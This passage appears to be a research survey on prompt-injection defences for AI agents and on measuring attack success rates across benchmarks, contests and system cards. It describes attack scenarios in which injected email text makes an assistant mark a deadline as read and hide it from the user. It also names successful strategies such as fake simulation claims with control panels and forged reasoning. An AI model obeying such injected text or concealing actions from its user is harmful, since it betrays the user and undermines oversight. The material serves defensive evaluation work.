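The argument for system-level defences is that they limit the damage even when the model fails completely. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, a compromised model can't send a secret over a network connection the system doesn't provide, or delete a file it can only read.

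The main objection is that someone has to know in advance what the agent should be allowed to do. In AgentDojo this is usually easy. Only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of the six open-ended tasks it identified there. Li and colleagues wrote 60 new tasks that all require replanning. The agent also has to follow some harmless instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. Utility in this table is without an attack, and the ASR is for a fixed template:

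| Defence | GPT-4o, utility | GPT-4o, ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL's 0% ASR means little here because it also completed none of the users' tasks. It writes its plan before reading anything, so it can't add a login step it learns about later. Progent can change its policy, but with more than 30 tools available it often chose the wrong permissions. These errors accumulated over long runs until it had blocked nearly every useful tool. By contrast, *AutoDojo* found that Progent reduced utility by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo's simpler tasks.

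Li and colleagues conclude that training the model may be more practical, because Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0% of the tasks with an ASR of 9.0%. That comparison is biased towards Meta-SecAlign, because the benchmark used only a fixed template and an adaptive search had already broken this model on AgentDojo. Some of the same researchers designed DRIFT, the best-performing system-level defence in the table.

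How much a policy reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends on the job. A rule against sending email doesn't hinder an assistant that only answers questions about a calendar. An assistant told to deal with whatever is in the inbox needs many permissions, and its user can't list them beforehand. Developers can have the agent ask the user to approve each unexpected step, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

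Even a modest request can cause this problem. If a user wants the assistant to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, a stranger's text must be able to trigger an action. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has worked out which tasks of this kind developers can secure.

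## Measuring and reporting robustness

Published attack success rates (ASRs) for Meta-SecAlign-70B on AgentDojo range from 2% to 96%, because an ASR depends as much on the attack as on the defence.

### What a robustness figure has to state

To interpret an ASR, a reader needs at least five facts about the test:

- The attacker's access to the model, white-box or black-box.
- The attacker's knowledge of the defence, which made a clear difference against MELON.
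- The query budget, meaning how many candidates the attack could try while preparing.
- The number of attempts that count towards the result, and whether one success among them is enough.
- The agent's utility with the defence in place, both with and without an attack.

Papers often fail to distinguish the query budget from the number of attempts. An attacker who tests 800 texts on a private copy of the assistant and then sends the victim one calendar invitation has used 800 queries but made only one attempt. Two papers use the term ASR for different measures. Nasr and colleagues count a task pair as broken if any of the 800 texts worked, while PISmith's single-attempt figures allow the attacker long practice but only one try at each test case.

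The right attack budget depends on the question. Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defence works at all, and argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. Someone estimating everyday risk would also want to know what the attack cost, because few criminals will rent a GPU cluster.

### One attempt and a hundred

Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of working, independent of the others. The attacker fails $k$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

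$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, an attacker who makes $k = 100$ independent attempts has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. This is one reason to take a small attack success rate (ASR) seriously. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% ASR against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

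The formula assumes that every task is equally easy to attack. If attacks always succeed on one of 100 tasks and never on the other 99, the average success rate for single attempts is again 1%, but the share of tasks broken after 100 attempts on each is still only 1%. More generally, if a single attempt on task $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the share of tasks broken after $k$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$. This is never higher than the formula gives for the average $p$, and it can be far lower.

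Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, show the difference:

| Attempts | Measured | If every case had a 4.7% chance | If 63% of cases had a 7.5% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The last column is an illustration. Its two numbers were chosen to match the measurements at one and 100 attempts, so only the middle row tests it, where it comes close. Anthropic's cases probably don't divide so neatly, and other patterns would fit too. But the equal-chance formula is clearly wrong at 100 attempts, where it predicts that almost nothing would survive.

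A developer deciding whether to deploy the agent needs the attack success rate for each task, because the overall rates of 4.7% and 63% don't show which tasks are vulnerable. If the failures cluster in a few tasks, such as approving code changes, the developer can remove the agent's permission to do those tasks and keep the rest. If the failures are spread evenly, every task becomes dangerous with enough attempts.

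### People against an automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with over 500 participants, ten models and five defences. Each challenge paired a user task with an injection task from AgentDojo and appeared twice, once with a defence and once without. Participants wrote the injected text, but they saw only a pseudonym for the model and didn't know whether a defence was in use. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it contained, and the shortest one on each challenge won $200, so participants had a reason to keep shortening their text after their first success. The overall winner received $8,000.

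The contest and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of tasks, model and defence. The contestants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

The crowd had many independent starts, while the search had only one run per scenario, so a comparison with individuals is fairer. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. The contest is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one run of this search misses, but not that a skilled person would beat ten runs.

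In the contest, PromptGuard appeared to make Gemini 2.5 Flash easier to attack, with the share of successful submissions rising from 9.3% without it to 23.8% with it. Spotlighting seemed to have the same effect, with the share rising from 28.8% to 43.7%. The defences probably didn't help the attackers. People may have solved the undefended version first and reused the text on the defended one, or better players may have submitted more often to one version than the other. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who resubmit the same text many times can lower the average. The success rate per submission therefore depends on who took part and how they played, as well as on the defence.

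### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, and published the results in March 2026. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code, or operate a computer through screenshots.

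In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the body of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read, omit the deadline from its summary, and give no sign that anything went wrong. Most scenarios required concealment as well as the harmful action, because users usually read only the agent's final answer. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model scored the answer for concealment.

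Attackers saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers know. However, they had only one turn, so they couldn't build an attack over several messages.

Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate (ASR), at 8.5% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Kimi K2 was at 4.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%. ASR was only weakly related to general ability, as measured by a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

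The successful attacks on Opus 4.5, about 0.5% of attempts, were also concentrated in some scenarios. People made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect them to break about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort could explain part of the gap, but Opus 4.5 probably resists attacks much better in some scenarios than in others.

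The concealment rule also lowered the figures. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action, and roughly half of those also met the other conditions for success. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter of the attempts that caused the action met them. If only the action counted, as in AgentDojo, Gemini's ASR would roughly double and Opus 4.5's would rise from 0.5% to about 2%.

Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 53% succeeded against Qwen3-VL-235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but Qwen3-VL-235B did worse here. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high ASR in the contest had come from operating a computer, where 16.2% of attack attempts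 succeeded.

Transfer between models was lopsided. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models at rates between 44% and 81%, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks able to break a well-trained model exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Alternatively, the people who broke Opus 4.5 may have been more skilled at writing injections. Participants could also reuse a text that worked on one model against the next, which would inflate transfer rates.

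One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each attack combined a claim that the agent was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. Among broader strategies, forged reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. That agrees with the role confusion experiments, although most models in the contest ran with their own reasoning switched off.

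The lopsided transfer is a problem for anyone testing a new model on saved attacks. Most of the 2,679 attacks had succeeded against weaker models, so Opus 4.5's 2.5% attack success rate mainly shows that it resists attacks that worked on those models. A single recorded success also doesn't mean that an attack is reliable. For several models, attacks that had succeeded once worked only about half the time when rerun on the same model.

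### Attackers that get several rounds

A saved attack can't be adjusted when the defender refuses it. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has one language model attack another for up to 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker sees every earlier response and can change its approach. The defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

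When Jain and colleagues scored only the attacker's first turn, the attack success rate was between 0% and 1%. Over 15 rounds with the same attackers, defenders and scenarios, it was between 8.3% and 19.0%, so a one-turn test would have made all the defenders look almost immune.

The increase doesn't by itself show that the attackers learned from the responses. The defender forgets each round, so later rounds are also extra attempts. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, which is within the measured range. A test could separate the two effects only by giving the attacker 15 first turns and no feedback.

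Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so testing with only one attacker model can miss more than half of the attacks that all three would find.

Overall averages hid large differences here too. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 8.3% and GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 11.1%, which Jain and colleagues treat as equivalent. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The published transcripts imply 15 runs per defender in each scenario, so these rates probably represent nine successes and one. That scenario would then account for over a third of Opus 4.6's failures. The defenders' rankings also varied between scenarios. Agreement between the rankings was 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement, so which model is most robust depends heavily on the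 job.

### Low scores from ignoring context

CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDyn, but its utility was also 0%. An easier benchmark can hide this weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that in most benchmarks the user's request already determines what the agent should do. A defence can then score well by keeping retrieved text from influencing the agent's decisions.

Suppose the user says, "If the event is at our office, book a meeting room. Otherwise, order a taxi." The agent has to read the calendar entry before it can choose. Wang and colleagues examined the designs of 41 defences and judged that 34 couldn't handle tasks like this. They based this judgement on the papers and did not test all 41 defences.

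Eight defences were tested on GPT-4o-mini with a benchmark called AgentPI. Its tasks include choosing between branches, copying a value from a document into a tool call, and following instructions that the user has told the agent to follow. The attacks are tailored to these tasks. For example, an attacker could falsely state that an event is at the office, so that the agent books a room, without interfering with the tools.

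Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool. Neither did much against attacks that changed a value, a condition or a calculation, because the resulting tool call was one the agent was allowed to make. Progent also cut utility to below 30%. It took 79% as long as the undefended agent, but it often stopped before finishing the task.

Nasr and colleagues had the same difficulty when testing attacks. They excluded CaMeL and similar defences because these fix the agent's plan before it reads any data, so attacks would fail in most of the scenarios. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the plan depends on retrieved data. Without such tasks in the benchmark, a defence that fails at much of an assistant's ordinary work will still show a low ASR and respectable utility.

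### A shared platform for tests

Researchers usually test a new defence with their own tasks, attacks and code. PIArena, a platform by Geng and colleagues, is designed to make results comparable by standardising the test format. Each test case contains the user's instruction, the surrounding text, the attacker's task, the correct answer to each task, and a category. An attack receives a test case and returns an injection, which the platform places at the beginning, middle or end of the text. A defence returns either an answer or a refusal. The platform computes utility and ASR the same way for every combination of attack and defence.

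Geng and colleagues compared eight defences on 13 sets of document tasks, with Qwen3-4B as the model. The "direct" attack just states the attacker's task. The "combined" one stacks several known templates. The adaptive attack has a language model rewrite the injection using ten strategies, then revise it according to how the defence responds. If the defence detects the text, the next version is subtler, and if the model ignores it, the next version is more forceful. These are some of the averages:

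| Defence | Utility, no attack | ASR, direct | ASR, combined | ASR, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 11% | 4% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 4% | 7% | 21% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from the text, looks excellent against both fixed attacks but poor against the adaptive one. Attention Tracker has the lowest ASR in every column because it flags nearly everything, including harmless documents, so it would look like the best defence if the table left out utility.

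Some of the adaptive attack's advantage comes from repetition, because it gets many tries per case and each fixed attack gets only one. It uses each defence's responses but no information about how the defence works. A defence that passes this test has therefore withstood a good general attack, but not one designed specifically against it.

A common format can't settle what counts as an injection. When Geng and colleagues planted false facts in documents that a model used to answer questions, the undefended model repeated the false answer in 81% of cases. Most of the defences helped little, and Attention Tracker again got its low rate by rejecting everything. The planted text needn't contain any instruction, so a defence would have to identify which statements are false. The false statement about the event's location in the calendar example poses the same problem.

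PIArena can also run its defences on agent benchmarks such as AgentDojo. But the published AgentDojo results use a fixed template, so they don't yet offer a standard adaptive test for agents. The choice of tasks can matter as much as the attack. Liu and colleagues found that the combined template succeeded every time against an 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign on long synthetic research papers, although the model's ASR is near 0% on existing benchmarks.

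### Figures from developers

Anthropic publishes detailed injection results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The figures for Opus 5 come from several tests. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes those from a Gray Swan benchmark, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the browser test. VentureBeat reports a coding test in which Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, targeted the older Opus 4.8.

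| Test | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
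| Coding, adaptive attacker, 1 attempt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% |
| The same, with product safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% |
| The same, with product safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |

The four results at 15 attempts can be compared because they use the same benchmark. Results with and without safeguards can also be compared within one test. The safeguards are separate programs that look for injections in what the agent reads and review risky actions before they run, so the lower figures with safeguards describe Anthropic's products. A developer who builds an agent on the bare model shouldn't expect those lower figures.

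Comparisons between tests are much less reliable. Against Opus 4.8, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded on the benchmark and 7.03% in the coding test, a fourteenfold difference. The attacker in the coding test adapts, whereas the benchmark appears to replay a fixed set of attacks. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. If the scenarios count equally, Opus 5's 2.0% attack success rate over 15 attempts could come entirely from one scenario in which just over half of the 15-attempt series succeed.

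A fixed collection may also favour developers who have seen similar attacks. After the competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models so that they could improve those models. Later models may therefore do better on familiar attacks than on new ones, and the published figures do not separate that effect from a general improvement.

Even well-informed readers can lose track of which test produced a number. The Decoder attributes Opus 4.5's 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, while VentureBeat attributes them to adaptive campaigns in coding environments. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 0% when operating a computer with extended thinking. Readers need to know which account is right to judge whether coding agents have improved since then.

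Other developers' figures are harder to compare with these. When GPT-5.2 was current, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures for attacks sustained over many turns. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red gives success rates for a strong trained attacker but not the number of attempts. Anthropic, a competitor, published the 20.0% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own system card. Google DeepMind's 2025 study of Gemini measured how often one optimised injection works across many conversations. That measure suits the case of an attacker who emails thousands of people, while Anthropic's figures measure how often an attacker who keeps trying succeeds.

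Zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is a strong result. But if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with it at the 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to the attackers in the test, and a larger sample would not extend it to attacks that nobody tried.

### What a failed attack shows

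One working injection refutes the claim that an agent is secure against attackers with a given access and budget, even if many others failed. The attacker must have stayed within the stated limits, and the success must be real. Refuting a claim about rates, such as "under 2% within 15 attempts", takes enough trials to show that the rate is higher, because one success is compatible with a low rate.

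A failed attack supports a claim of security only as far as that attack would have exposed a weak defence. Let $s$ be the chance that the attack breaks a weak defence, and suppose it never breaks a strong one. A failure then multiplies the odds that the defence is strong by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Someone who is 50% confident that a defence is strong should become about 91% confident after it withstands an attack that breaks nine in ten weak defences. If the attack breaks only one in ten, their confidence should rise to just 53%. If it breaks none, their confidence should stay at 50%, however many times the tester repeats the attack.

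Nobody knows $s$ exactly, but a tester can estimate it roughly by running the attack on the same agent without the defence. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, AgentDojo's fixed template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with any of seven defences or with none, so its failures give no evidence about the defences. Success against the undefended agent isn't enough either, because the attack must also be able to exploit the weaknesses the defence is likely to have. The same template worked on some pairs against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence and on none with MELON, but the evolutionary search then broke MELON in most cases.

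Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can't prove a defence robust. At best, it can show that determined attempts to break the defence failed. They advise designers to attack their own defences by hand, because the person who built a defence is often best placed to find its weak point. They also advise designers to publish their code so that others can try, and want companies to tell human testers exactly which defences are in use. A designer who follows this advice may report a higher attack success rate than a competitor who tests with a fixed template, so a reader who compares only the two numbers may pick the wrong defence.
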